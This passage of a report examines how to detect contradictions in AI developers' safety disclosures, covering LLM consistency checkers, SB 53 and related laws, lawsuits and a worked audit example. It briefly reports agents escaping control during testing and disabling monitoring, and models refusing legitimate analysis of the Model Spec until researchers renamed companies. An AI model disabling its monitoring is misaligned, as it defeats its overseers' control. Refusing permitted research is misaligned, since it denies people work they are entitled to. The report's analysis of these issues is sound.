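| 1, 4, 5, 6 | Consistent | It also needs claim 2 or claim 3. |
| 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Inconsistent | It needs claim 3 but not claim 2. |
| 1, 3 | Consistent | It needs at least one of claims 4 to 6. |
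| 1, 3, 5, 6 | Inconsistent | It does not need claim 4. |
| 1, 3, 6 | Consistent | It needs claim 5. |
| 1, 3, 5 | Inconsistent | It does not need claim 6. |

The search keeps claims 4 to 6 in the group while it works through claims 1 to 3, so it can find a conflict that depends on claims from both halves of the list.

For a set this small, the simpler method of dropping one claim at a time and asking whether the conflict remains would have taken seven questions instead of nine. QuickXplain needs fewer questions for larger sets. If three of 100 claims conflict, it needs a few dozen at most, while the simpler method needs 101.

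A single wrong answer from the judge can make the result wrong. If the judge wrongly calls all six claims consistent, the search never starts. If it wrongly calls claims 1 and 3 inconsistent, QXR reports a conflict between the rule and the rating, which are compatible. He and colleagues asked each question only once, though repeating questions or using several different judges might catch some of these mistakes.

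The removal step is less useful to an auditor than the search, because QXR chooses among claims 1, 3 and 5 by a fixed rule unrelated to which one is false.

### How QXR performed

He and colleagues tested QXR on groups of about 30 claims. They compared it with asking the same model once, in a single prompt, to return the largest consistent set. Some groups came from VitaminC and others from FEVER, another collection of factual claims with evidence for and against them. The table gives the share of sound claims that each method kept:

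| Model | VitaminC, asked once | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, asked once | FEVER, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.617 | 0.957 | 0.901 | 0.947 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.574 | 0.968 | 0.984 | 0.958 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.730 | 0.990 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.926 | 0.995 | 0.975 | 0.980 |

Models asked once usually removed the contradictions but also threw out many sound claims. Other prompts, including instructions to reason step by step, mostly produced the same pattern.

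When each model was asked once on VitaminC, only 65% of the claims Opus 4.6 kept were sound, compared with at least 95% for the other models. On FEVER, the figure for Opus 4.6 was 99.5%. He et al. suggest that VitaminC's contradictions are subtler, but that doesn't explain why weaker models did better. Perhaps Opus 4.6 sometimes gave its answer in a form that the scoring software couldn't read. If so, the jump from 0.574 to 0.968 overstates how much QXR helped.

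These scores show how many sound claims survive, but an auditor mainly wants to know how many contradictions the program missed, which we can estimate roughly from the published averages. A typical VitaminC group has 28 claims and four planted contradictions, so 24 claims can stay. With Sonnet 4.5, QXR kept about 23 of them, but 2.5% of the claims it kept, or about 0.6 per group, should have been removed. It therefore missed roughly one contradiction in seven. Asking Sonnet 4.5 once missed only about one in a hundred, but it also discarded nine sound claims per group. An auditor with time to check every discarded claim might prefer this simpler method.

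On FEVER, asking Opus 4.6 once did slightly better than QXR, which may be partly because of how QXR makes repairs. In these experiments it treated all the claims as one group, so each round isolated one conflict and removed one claim from it. FEVER's conflicts often share a claim, and removing that claim would resolve several of them at once. When QXR has found only one of these conflicts, it can't identify the shared claim, so it may remove a different one and have to remove more later.

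In a third test, the claims were passages that a search system had retrieved, some of which gave incompatible answers to the same question. This test is closer to real use than the other two. QXR improved the overall scores of four of the five models, but Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.882 to 0.870. The benefit was smaller for the strongest models.

The biggest gap in the results is that they don't show whether a judge would recognise a conflict among three or more claims. VitaminC's planted contradictions are all pairs. FEVER's conflicts set a false claim against evidence that can include several statements, but He and colleagues don't give separate results for the larger conflicts. They also cite research suggesting that language models struggle with odd-or-even problems like the eleven claims about the filter.

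### Conflicting rules in OpenAI's Model Spec

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched the August 18, 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec for contradictions that nobody had planted. Because the Model Spec consists mostly of rules, they needed a definition of inconsistency that doesn't depend on truth. They called two rules inconsistent if both could apply in a situation where no response would satisfy both.

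Their program, VeriSpec, first splits the document into 405 rules. For each rule, it records when the rule applies, what it requires, and any examples or exceptions elsewhere in the Spec that affect its meaning. OpenAI assigns each section a level of authority, and a higher-level rule overrides a lower-level one if they conflict, so VeriSpec compares only rules at the same level. Because that still leaves too many pairs to check one by one, the program sorts the rules by topic into 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules each.

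A language model, Claude Opus 5, then reads each group five times. It may report a conflict only if it can do three things:

- describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply
- explain why no response could satisfy both
- show that nothing else in the Spec settles the matter

The program produced 13 candidate contradictions, and two reviewers confirmed five of them. Running it cost $55.62, or $11.12 per confirmed case, not counting the reviewers' time.

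In one confirmed case, the Spec requires models to obey applicable local law and to tell users when they have left something out for legal reasons. A model could not follow both rules in a country that banned certain information and also banned any mention that it was missing. In most countries a model can follow both without difficulty, so the rules conflict only when combined with a third claim, that such a law applies.

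Requiring a concrete situation made a large difference. When Xie and colleagues gave Opus 5 the same groups of rules and simply asked for inconsistencies, it reported 221, of which reviewers confirmed three. An exception or example in the Spec resolved many of the others. Giving the model the whole document worked even worse. Two versions of this test produced 9 and 16 reports, and reviewers confirmed none of them.

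At least one of the five confirmed cases is debatable. The Spec permits polite answers that avoid worsening a user's worries about self-image, and it also has a rule against flattery. In the situation VeriSpec found, a mother describes conduct that endangers her child and asks the model to say she isn't a bad mom. The first rule only permits politeness (its wording is "may"), so a model that declines to reassure her follows both rules. Under Xie and colleagues' definition, this isn't an inconsistency, though OpenAI might still want to clarify the wording. OpenAI's staff responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally, but they may not have agreed with every one.

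The number of conflicts VeriSpec missed is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many the Spec contains. The list of candidates reached 13 only on the fifth reading, so a sixth might have added more. VeriSpec also checks rules only in pairs, so it would miss three rules that conflict only as a group.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values that include honesty and care. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it also dropped much of the detailed style guidance. These changes may have removed some of the five conflicts, and the new text may contain others. Checking each new version would be cheap, at about $56 a run.

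### Inferring flaws from disagreement between models

An earlier study, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), tested the Model Spec indirectly, through the behaviour of models. It started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations. Language models wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two of these values, and twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The study classed requests with widely varying scores as high disagreement.

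The researchers then asked three models to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Spec. They reasoned that if the Spec gives clear guidance, at least one of several very different answers should comply, so if every answer breaks a rule, perhaps no answer could have complied. All five models failed on 0.7% of the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed least, and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most.

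In one type of case, a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Answering may break the Spec's safety rules, while refusing breaks its rule that models should assume good intentions.

Xie and colleagues object that disagreement between models is an unreliable sign of a flaw in the Spec. OpenAI's models may differ because of how the company trained them, and outsiders don't know which version of the Spec it used for each model. The models may also all resolve a real conflict in the same way, leaving no disagreement to notice. In an example from Zhang and colleagues that supports this second point, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers saw a tension between the Spec's rules on accuracy and its rules on presenting any point of view, but measuring disagreement would not have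 revealed it.

The judging is also uncertain. The three judges agreed only moderately, with any two giving the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. The 9.7% figure counts an answer as a failure if at least two judges objected. If one objection is enough, it rises to 49.4%. Because the results are this sensitive to the scoring rule, the study can't reliably count the Spec's flaws. It is more useful for finding passages that somebody should read closely.

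The study does have one advantage over VeriSpec in that it shows which unclear passages go along with differences in how models behave, while VeriSpec can find a conflict between rules that may never matter in practice.

### Ratings and the best split

QXR and VeriSpec both rely on yes-or-no verdicts, but in 2024 Huntsman and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 rate pairs of claims from 0 (inconsistent) to 10 (consistent), repeating each question 100 times. ChatGPT 3.5 sometimes confused inconsistency with falsehood. It gave a 0 to the pair "the theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated" and "the earth is flat", with the explanation that science supports one and rejects the other. Both claims could be true together, so the rating should have been high. ChatGPT 4 made no obvious mistakes of this kind.

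They also tried three claims that conflict only as a group: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. The first and third claims are compatible, but ChatGPT 4 often gave that pair a lower rating, and the researchers took this as a sign that the method could detect the conflict. A judge that rated every pair correctly would have given all three pairs a 10 and missed the contradiction.

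Later work turns the ratings into a graph, with claims as points and lines joining related claims. Each line has a weight from −1 for inconsistent claims to +1 for consistent ones. A program then splits the claims into an accepted group and a rejected group. It scores a split by adding up the weights of the lines between the groups and reversing the sign, so separating inconsistent claims raises the score and separating consistent ones lowers it.

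Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, tested whether language models can build such graphs. They generated artificial claims, such as whether a kitchen is hot or bright, so that they knew the correct graph. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best models in the test, scored 0.90 out of 1 when few claims were related, but only 0.69 when most were. The claims in a system card about a single model are probably closer to the second case.

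*Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) applied the method to real disputes. One example uses six claims about ending the war in Ukraine, drawn from a televised White House meeting in February 2025. The best of the 32 possible splits separated three claims in favour of diplomacy and an early ceasefire from three about Russia's past conduct and the need for guarantees. Three lines of weight −1 and three of weight +0.5 ran between the groups, for a score of 1.5.

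The score doesn't show which group to accept. Huntsman chose the second group because it contained a claim he regarded as an established fact, that Russia has occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and broken agreements. He notes that in other cases a person has to decide. An auditor would also have to decide, unless outside evidence had already confirmed one of the developer's claims.

A weight of −1 also doesn't guarantee a contradiction. One line in this example joins the claim that diplomacy is the best way to achieve peace to the claim that diplomacy between Ukraine and Russia has repeatedly failed. Both could be true if the alternatives were worse. The method measures how strongly claims count against each other, which is useful for mapping an argument but would produce false alarms in an audit.

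The method also fails on the rule, the rating and the release. Any two of these claims are compatible, so a correct graph joins all three with lines of +1. Keeping the claims together scores 0, while moving any one of them to the other group cuts two lines and scores −2. The best split therefore accepts all three claims, although they can't all be true. Huntsman and Thomas acknowledge that the classic version of the method has no natural way to relate three or more claims at once, and they describe a more general version that could do so.

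### Long collections of policies

The newest of these tests, *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to the size of an audit. It looked for contradictions across 100 personnel policies from a local government and 43 from the University of South Florida. The researchers planted 100 contradictions in the first collection and 50 in the second, about half within one document and the rest between two. For contradictions between documents, they rewrote the planted sentence in the vocabulary of the document it was added to, so that similar wording wouldn't give it away.

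The local government's policies contain 1,755 usable sentences, which form more than 1.5 million pairs. The program first adds a short note to each sentence on what it covers and whom it applies to. It then has a model write a sentence that would contradict the real one, and uses both to search for the 25 closest matches. This leaves about 31,000 pairs. A small, cheap model cuts them to 490, and a stronger one makes the final decision on each pair after reading the five sentences before and after each of its two sentences.

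With GPT-5.1 making the final decision, the program found 76 of the 100 planted contradictions and raised 5 false alarms. Without the surrounding sentences, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms. On the university's policies, it found 43 of the 50 either way, and including the surrounding sentences cut the false alarms from 29 to 6. The next sentence often contained an exception that resolved the apparent conflict.

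The false-alarm figures are slightly too low because the researchers left out reports in which the program paired a planted sentence with a real one that they hadn't intended as its partner. Someone using the program would have to read these reports too.

The program was much worse at finding contradictions between documents than within one, and finding those between documents matters more for safety disclosures. In the local government's policies, the models making the final decision found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within a document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents.

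In most of the cases GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected, it classified the two sentences as covering different situations. Giving the model tools to search for more context did not help, partly because the extra material gave it more grounds for dismissing a conflict.

Sami and colleagues also asked models to read each document whole and list its contradictions. The models found more than 90% of the planted ones, but less than 14% of their reports were correct. This fits what Xie and colleagues saw with the Model Spec.

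The researchers then looked for contradictions they hadn't planted. They found three in the university's policies. For example, two policies require different forms for the same report of discrimination. In 750 pages of US Defense Department personnel rules, they found 30 possible contradictions, of which only two remained after a vote by four models and a check by hand.

The paper contains a small contradiction. Its introduction gives the program's lead over the two rival approaches as 23 to 51 points, but its conclusion gives it as 23 to 59 points over one and 41 to 61 over the other. The program might have detected this conflict, which involves only two sentences, but it would miss the one among the rule, the rating and the release because it never checks for conflicts among more than two sentences.

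### False alarms and missed conflicts in real documents

Inserted contradictions are probably easier to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* tested software that reviews scientific papers, and every system did worse on real mistakes than on inserted contradictions. In a sample of 50 inserted contradictions, human raters judged that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the sentences around them. A program could use that awkwardness as a clue without identifying the conflict.

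*Beyond Imitation* (2026) deals with scientific papers, but company documents provide similar evidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) tested two language models, each with two kinds of prompt, on finding contradictions in real privacy policies. The four combinations reported 125 contradictions in total. The researchers checked these reports by hand and found only 18 different contradictions that were real. More than one combination reported a few of the 18, so about a fifth of the 125 reports were correct.

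Only three of the 18 contradictions turned up in more than one search. When searches overlap this little, there are usually many more left to find. The researchers had no complete list of the contradictions in these policies, so they couldn't calculate how many had been missed by all four combinations.

Models used to check safety disclosures may also refuse the task, because the documents discuss weapons and hacking. Xie and colleagues found that commercial models often refused to analyse the Model Spec in depth until the researchers replaced the names of companies and models with invented ones. Even then, Claude Fable 5.1 blocked most of their requests under Anthropic's restrictions on cybersecurity content. An auditor would need to record every refusal, because a passage the software skipped could otherwise be mistaken for one it found consistent.

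No one appears to have published a test set made from real AI safety disclosures. Such a set could start with the cases critics have already documented. xAI's limit on lying, the score of Grok Code Fast 1 and the model's release would test whether a program can combine three claims from two documents. OpenAI's two uses of "severe harm" would test whether the program mistakes a difference in definitions for a contradiction.

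The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would be a harder test, because the conflict depends on a claim that appears in neither document. None of the experiments tested whether software can find such a claim.

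## When the law treats mismatched statements as misleading

A company doesn't break the law merely by contradicting itself. Courts usually ask whether a particular statement was false or misleading, or whether the company broke a promise it had a legal duty to keep. A contradiction can help prove such a case, but the court still has to work out which claim is false, and often how the company came to make it.

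### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and the company's internal use of its models. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, which should make it riskier to weaken a promise without saying so.

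The law also bans all frontier developers, large or small, from saying anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they handle those risks. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless mistake isn't exempt.

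The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can reach $1 million, or about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just large enough to be covered. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

In the example of the rule, the rating and the release, the legal result depends on what went wrong. Suppose the rule is in the company's framework and safeguard S protects against a catastrophic risk:

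| What went wrong | Possible violation | Can the good-faith exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The company broke the rule. | Failing to comply with its own framework | No |
| The rating was wrong. | A false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes |
| The release note was wrong, and model M did have S. | A false statement about how the company manages the risk | Yes |

In the first row, the company can't defend itself by saying that it published the wrong rule, because it has to comply with the framework it published. It can still dispute what the rule means, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. In the other two rows, the exception might protect a company whose staff reasonably relied on a faulty test. That defense weakens if the company repeats the statement after someone points out the contradiction.

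Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before passing it. The amendments, listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. They also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures, so summaries of those assessments now go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

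Dropping the audits matters most for checking whether statements are consistent with one another, because an outsider can't compare a public statement with a confidential one. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and makes enforcement depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

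### New York, Connecticut and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes duties much like California's. Developers must publish a framework and a report on each new model, and send the state confidential risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries and incident reports they send must not be materially false or misleading.

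Different reporting deadlines could produce mismatched statements. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. A developer might honestly tell New York that an incident affected one system and later tell California that it affected three. An auditor would need the date of each report to know whether the two reports conflict.

According to Pao and colleagues, Connecticut's S.B. 5 requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of all anonymised internal reports of catastrophic risk. If a company had told investors that the risk was small, and a disaster then lowered its share price, investors could use those summaries to argue that its leaders knew it was larger. SB 53 similarly requires large developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously, and to share the reports and the company's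 responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter send their framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The office can therefore compare documents that the public sees only in part. Under the Act, the European Commission can also fine a developer that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These fines can therefore cover omissions, whereas US investors often can't sue over something a company simply left out.

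### Half-truths and omissions

Suppose a developer gave model M four tests for help with biological weapons, and M passed three. "M passed all four tests" would be false. "M passed three tests for help with biological weapons" would be true, but it could mislead readers into thinking there were only three. Lawyers call this a half-truth. Saying nothing about the tests would be a pure omission.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), investors accused a company of hiding the threat that an international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel posed to its subsidiary's business. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that investors can sue over a half-truth, but not a pure omission, under Rule 10b-5(b), a federal rule against securities fraud. A pure omission doesn't support a claim under that rule even if another regulation required the company to disclose the information.

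A company that says nothing still runs some legal risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission can act against a company that leaves out required information, according to *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*, a summary by the law firm Patterson Belknap. A company may also be liable for pure omissions under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the document a company files to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed such a document in November 2026, so it is open to claims that a private company doesn't face.

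Two true statements in different documents can also mislead together. Suppose a framework states that the developer normally tests whether models can help with biological weapons before releasing them, and a product note states that model M passed all its pre-release tests. Both statements are true, but the developer made an exception for M and skipped the biological weapons test. Someone who read both documents would probably conclude that M had passed it.

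One can reasonably argue that the product note is a half-truth. Under Rule 10b-5(b), US courts judge statements "in the light of the circumstances under which they were made", and the company's own framework is arguably one of those circumstances. Courts also ask whether a missing fact would have changed the "total mix" of information available to investors, which isn't limited to one document.

The company could also argue that the word "normally" warned readers there could be exceptions and, if a third document disclosed this one, that investors already had the information. The Macquarie decision doesn't resolve the question because, according to a commentary in the National Law Review, the Court did not decide what counts as a "statement made" or when an omission makes one misleading. SB 53 doesn't define "misleading" either, so a California court would have to decide how far to read a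 developer's documents together.

### The argument from Cooley

Pao, Brien and Quinn, partners at Cooley, a law firm that advises companies, argue that the new disclosure laws give regulators and investors a record to compare with everything else a company says. A company whose statements don't match could be liable under both an AI law and securities, fraud or consumer protection law. SB 53 leaves this possible because it preserves people's rights under other laws, even though only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's own penalties.

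In one example, a company's transparency report describes a system for reporting incidents in one family of models. The company's chief executive then tells investors that it has such a system for every AI product customers build on those models. The report could help investors show that the executive's statement was misleading.

The best precedent cited is a securities lawsuit involving Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car subsidiary. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to tell regulators what had actually happened. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and let key claims proceed. The court found the gaps enough for investors to allege that the statements were false and that Cruise had the state of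 mind securities fraud requires. It did not find that Cruise had committed fraud.

The court also ruled that investors could sue over the description of the cars as having "Level 4" autonomy, because an industry standard defines it, but not over "fully driverless", which reasonable people would take to mean only that no safety driver was on board. A claim that an AI model is below the High threshold might also be testable against a definition, though the developer usually wrote that definition itself and may have more freedom to interpret it.

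Cooley's lawyers advise companies to review all their AI statements together, use each term consistently, and record the factual basis for a claim before making it. These steps would reduce contradictions. But the lawyers also suggest checking for words like "all" and "every", and call plain, nontechnical language "the safer course" because a court is less likely to measure it against a definition. The latter advice would protect the company but leave readers with fewer claims they can test.

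Law firms have a commercial reason to emphasise legal risk, and the number of cases is still small. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up 7% from 2024. That count covers all such suits, so it doesn't show how many involved inconsistent records.

### Lawsuits so far

No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 yet. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project alleged another violation in September 2026. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over its models, and the group said OpenAI had not published them. Most omissions don't contradict an earlier claim, but a missing document can if the developer promised to publish it.

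SB 53 also didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, though some uses of deception by a model can also count. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

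California's November lawsuit over the attack relies on older laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is 400 times that amount, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Both numbers can be accurate, because disclosing 27 incidents isn't the same as claiming there were no others. If OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list, the statement would have been false. If it had only implied that the list was complete, the state could call it a half-truth. The court would also need to know whether both counts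 covered the same period and used the same definition of an incident.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified. The company also said it had been transparent and had published detailed technical reports. The complaint uses some of OpenAI's disclosures against it, citing the company's report that its internal agents could disable monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

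Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed a broader suit on November 12. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), they rely on concerns "voiced by the companies' own leaders". Bot Mutiny's blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint quotes executives' warnings of catastrophic harm. No court has ruled on the suit.

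Those warnings can support the suit as evidence that the danger is real and that the companies knew about it, even if they don't contradict anything else the companies said. An executive can consistently believe that AI might be catastrophic and that their company should build it, for example because they expect a less careful competitor to build it otherwise. The plaintiffs would have a contradiction only if the company had also denied the danger or made some other claim that couldn't be true if the warning was.

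### More consistent or only thinner

Supporters of these laws can argue that liability gives companies a reason to compare their own documents before someone else does. SB 53 also limits how much a company can leave out. A framework that skips one of the ten subjects doesn't comply. A company that redacts a passage must generally describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The good-faith exception gives honest developers less reason to fear a penalty for one wrong number.

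The opposing argument is that a company can cover every required subject without making any precise promises. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill sets no specific standards for the disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail required in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. A strict numerical limit creates a legal risk with each model release, while "we will consider the results" creates very little. Anthropic's separate compliance document and xAI's decision to drop its limit on lying both fit this argument, though neither proves that the law was the cause.

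The law pushes companies to cover more subjects and use terms consistently, but it also rewards them for replacing firm limits with general language. No one appears to have measured which effect is larger. Wan and colleagues found a large fall in transparency scores in 2025, but that was before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A better test would count the firm commitments and numerical limits in each company's framework before and after that date, and compare the counts with those for developers the law doesn't cover.

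Lawmakers could discourage vagueness by requiring a minimum level of detail. Independent auditors could compare the confidential reports with the public ones.

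## How an auditor can test a set of disclosures as a whole

Nobody appears to have tested a complete method for finding contradictions in AI developers' disclosures. An auditor can still put one together from steps that have some support of their own, though several depend on judgement:

| Step | Best available support |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the set of documents and save a copy of each version. | Financial auditing practice, and Zhu's discovery of files that developers had replaced under the same address or label |
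| 2. Extract the claims. | Mostly judgement |
| 3. Write out each claim's model, date, setting and definitions. | Experiments in which software raised fewer false alarms after reading the surrounding text |
| 4. Link claims that share a subject. | Experiments, though software missed many conflicts between documents |
| 5. Look for loops, and for rules whose conditions another document meets. | A proof that loops can hide conflicts, but spotting them in prose takes judgement |
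| 6. Test groups of claims, not only pairs. | A proof that checking pairs isn't enough, but no test on real disclosures |
| 7. Shrink each conflict to a minimal one. | A proof, and experiments on planted conflicts |
| 8. Look for a scope qualifier that removes the conflict. | Experiments on people and software |
| 9. Put the conflict to the developer. | Financial auditing practice |
| 10. Record the answer as a new claim and test again. | Mostly judgement |

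### Choosing the documents and the claims

Judgement matters most at the start, because the later steps won't reveal if the auditor left out a document or misread a claim. An auditor who chooses documents after noticing something suspicious may also pick the ones that make the developer look bad. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for outside audits of AI developers, recommends that auditors write down their questions and criteria for success before they see any results. It makes sense to write down the list of documents beforehand too.

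*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) points out that a safety claim can be implicit, for example when a table of test results suggests that a risk is under control. An auditor therefore can't extract every claim by copying out sentences. The auditor can include an implicit claim but should mark it as inferred, because the developer can fairly deny having made it. The contradiction that critics saw in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex documents depended on an inferred claim.

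Samadi considers a claim ready for audit when readers can identify its subject, its scope, the threat it concerns, the evidence, the standard for judging that evidence and the decision that follows. An auditor looking for contradictions also needs the claim's date and the developer's definitions of its terms.

An auditor can't test every possible group of claims, so they have to choose which ones to test. The method that He and colleagues developed looks for conflicts only within "scopes", which are user-defined groups of claims whose joint consistency matters. An auditor could make one scope for each model. A company-wide rule would then need to be in the scope of every model it might cover, because the method wouldn't compare a rule placed alone in a scope with any other claim.

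### Eight claims from an invented developer

Tarnbrook is an invented developer, and Heron is its newest model. Suppose an auditor has extracted eight claims from four Tarnbrook documents:

| No. | Document | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety framework, in force since 1 March | Before release, an outside firm tests the safeguards of every model that can act online without approval. |
| 2 | System card, 10 June | Heron can browse websites and submit forms without a person approving each step. |
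| 3 | System card, 10 June | Heron refused 98% of the requests in the refusal test, each of which concerned either biology or hacking. |
| 4 | Risk report, 20 July | Heron refused 97% of the biology requests in the refusal test. |
| 5 | Risk report, 20 July | Heron refused 94% of the hacking requests in the refusal test. |
| 6 | Risk report, 20 July | No customer has got round Heron's biology filter. |
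| 7 | Incident report, 2 September | A customer got round Heron's biology filter on 14 July. |
| 8 | Incident report, 2 September | Outside testing of Heron's safeguards began on 3 August, nearly eight weeks after Heron's release. |

These claims form 28 pairs. A reader who compared every pair would probably flag one conflict, between claims 6 and 7, which turns out not to be real. They would also miss two real conflicts, because each appears only when three claims are read together.

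The apparent contradiction between claims 6 and 7 disappears when the auditor writes out the dates. Tarnbrook published its risk report on 20 July, six days after the incident, but according to a note at the front, the report describes the situation on 30 June. Claim 6 therefore means that no customer had got round the filter by 30 June, which is compatible with an incident in July. The auditor should still ask when Tarnbrook learned of the incident. If its staff already knew on 20 July, the report could have misled readers without containing a false sentence.

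Claim 1 requires outside testing before release for models that "can act online without approval". Claim 2 describes Heron in different words, so the auditor has to look up what Tarnbrook means by acting online. Suppose the framework's glossary defines it as sending information to a website or changing anything on it. Submitting a form then counts, so the rule covers Heron. Claim 8 conflicts with that rule because it puts the start of outside testing nearly eight weeks after release.

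Suppose the auditor finds this conflict while reading all the claims about Heron's safeguards (claims 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8). The conflict remains without claims 6 and 7, but removing any one of the other three resolves it. Without claim 1, Tarnbrook might owe no outside test. Without claim 2, Heron might need a person's approval for everything it does online. Without claim 8, a firm might have tested Heron in May. Claims 1, 2 and 8 are therefore a minimal conflict.

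The three refusal rates can't all be right either. The test contains only biology and hacking requests, so the overall rate has to lie between the rates for the two subjects, however many requests there are of each. It can't be 98% if the rates are 97% for biology and 94% for hacking. Any two of the figures could be right together. For example, if Heron refused 97% of biology requests and 98% of all requests, it must have refused more than 98% of hacking requests.

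After writing down both conflicts and before contacting Tarnbrook, the auditor should look for explanations in the documents, such as a footnote limiting a figure to one version of Heron. Suppose nothing in the four documents resolves either conflict.

### Testing the developer's answers

Tarnbrook answers both questions. It says that an outside firm tested a version of Heron in April, that Tarnbrook made no significant changes to the model before releasing it, and that the testing that began in August was of the released version. It also says that the risk report's refusal rates of 97% and 94% describe the April version, and that the released version refused 98% of requests because Tarnbrook had retrained the model in May.

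Each answer would settle the conflict it addresses, if the framework lets a test of an earlier version count, but the two answers are hard to reconcile. Tarnbrook says it can rely on the April test because Heron didn't change significantly, yet it attributes the better refusal rate to retraining. The April version must have failed to refuse between 3% and 6% of requests, and the released version failed to refuse 2%, so the retraining cut failures by at least a third. If that was a significant change, the April test doesn't show that the released model's safeguards worked.

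An auditor who filed each answer under its own question could easily miss this. After adding the answers to the list and testing the whole list again, the auditor can see that the next question is what Tarnbrook counts as a significant change. A definition Tarnbrook wrote before April would be much more convincing than one it wrote in reply to the auditor.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies set points in an audit to correct errors and add evidence. Auditors would record the replies so readers can see the company's objections, and unresolved disputes could go to arbitration. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it. An outsider working from public documents has weaker grounds for doing so, because the company never agreed to an audit. The outsider can fairly report that Tarnbrook didn't answer, but shouldn't treat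 its silence as an admission.

### How financial auditors handle the rest of an annual report

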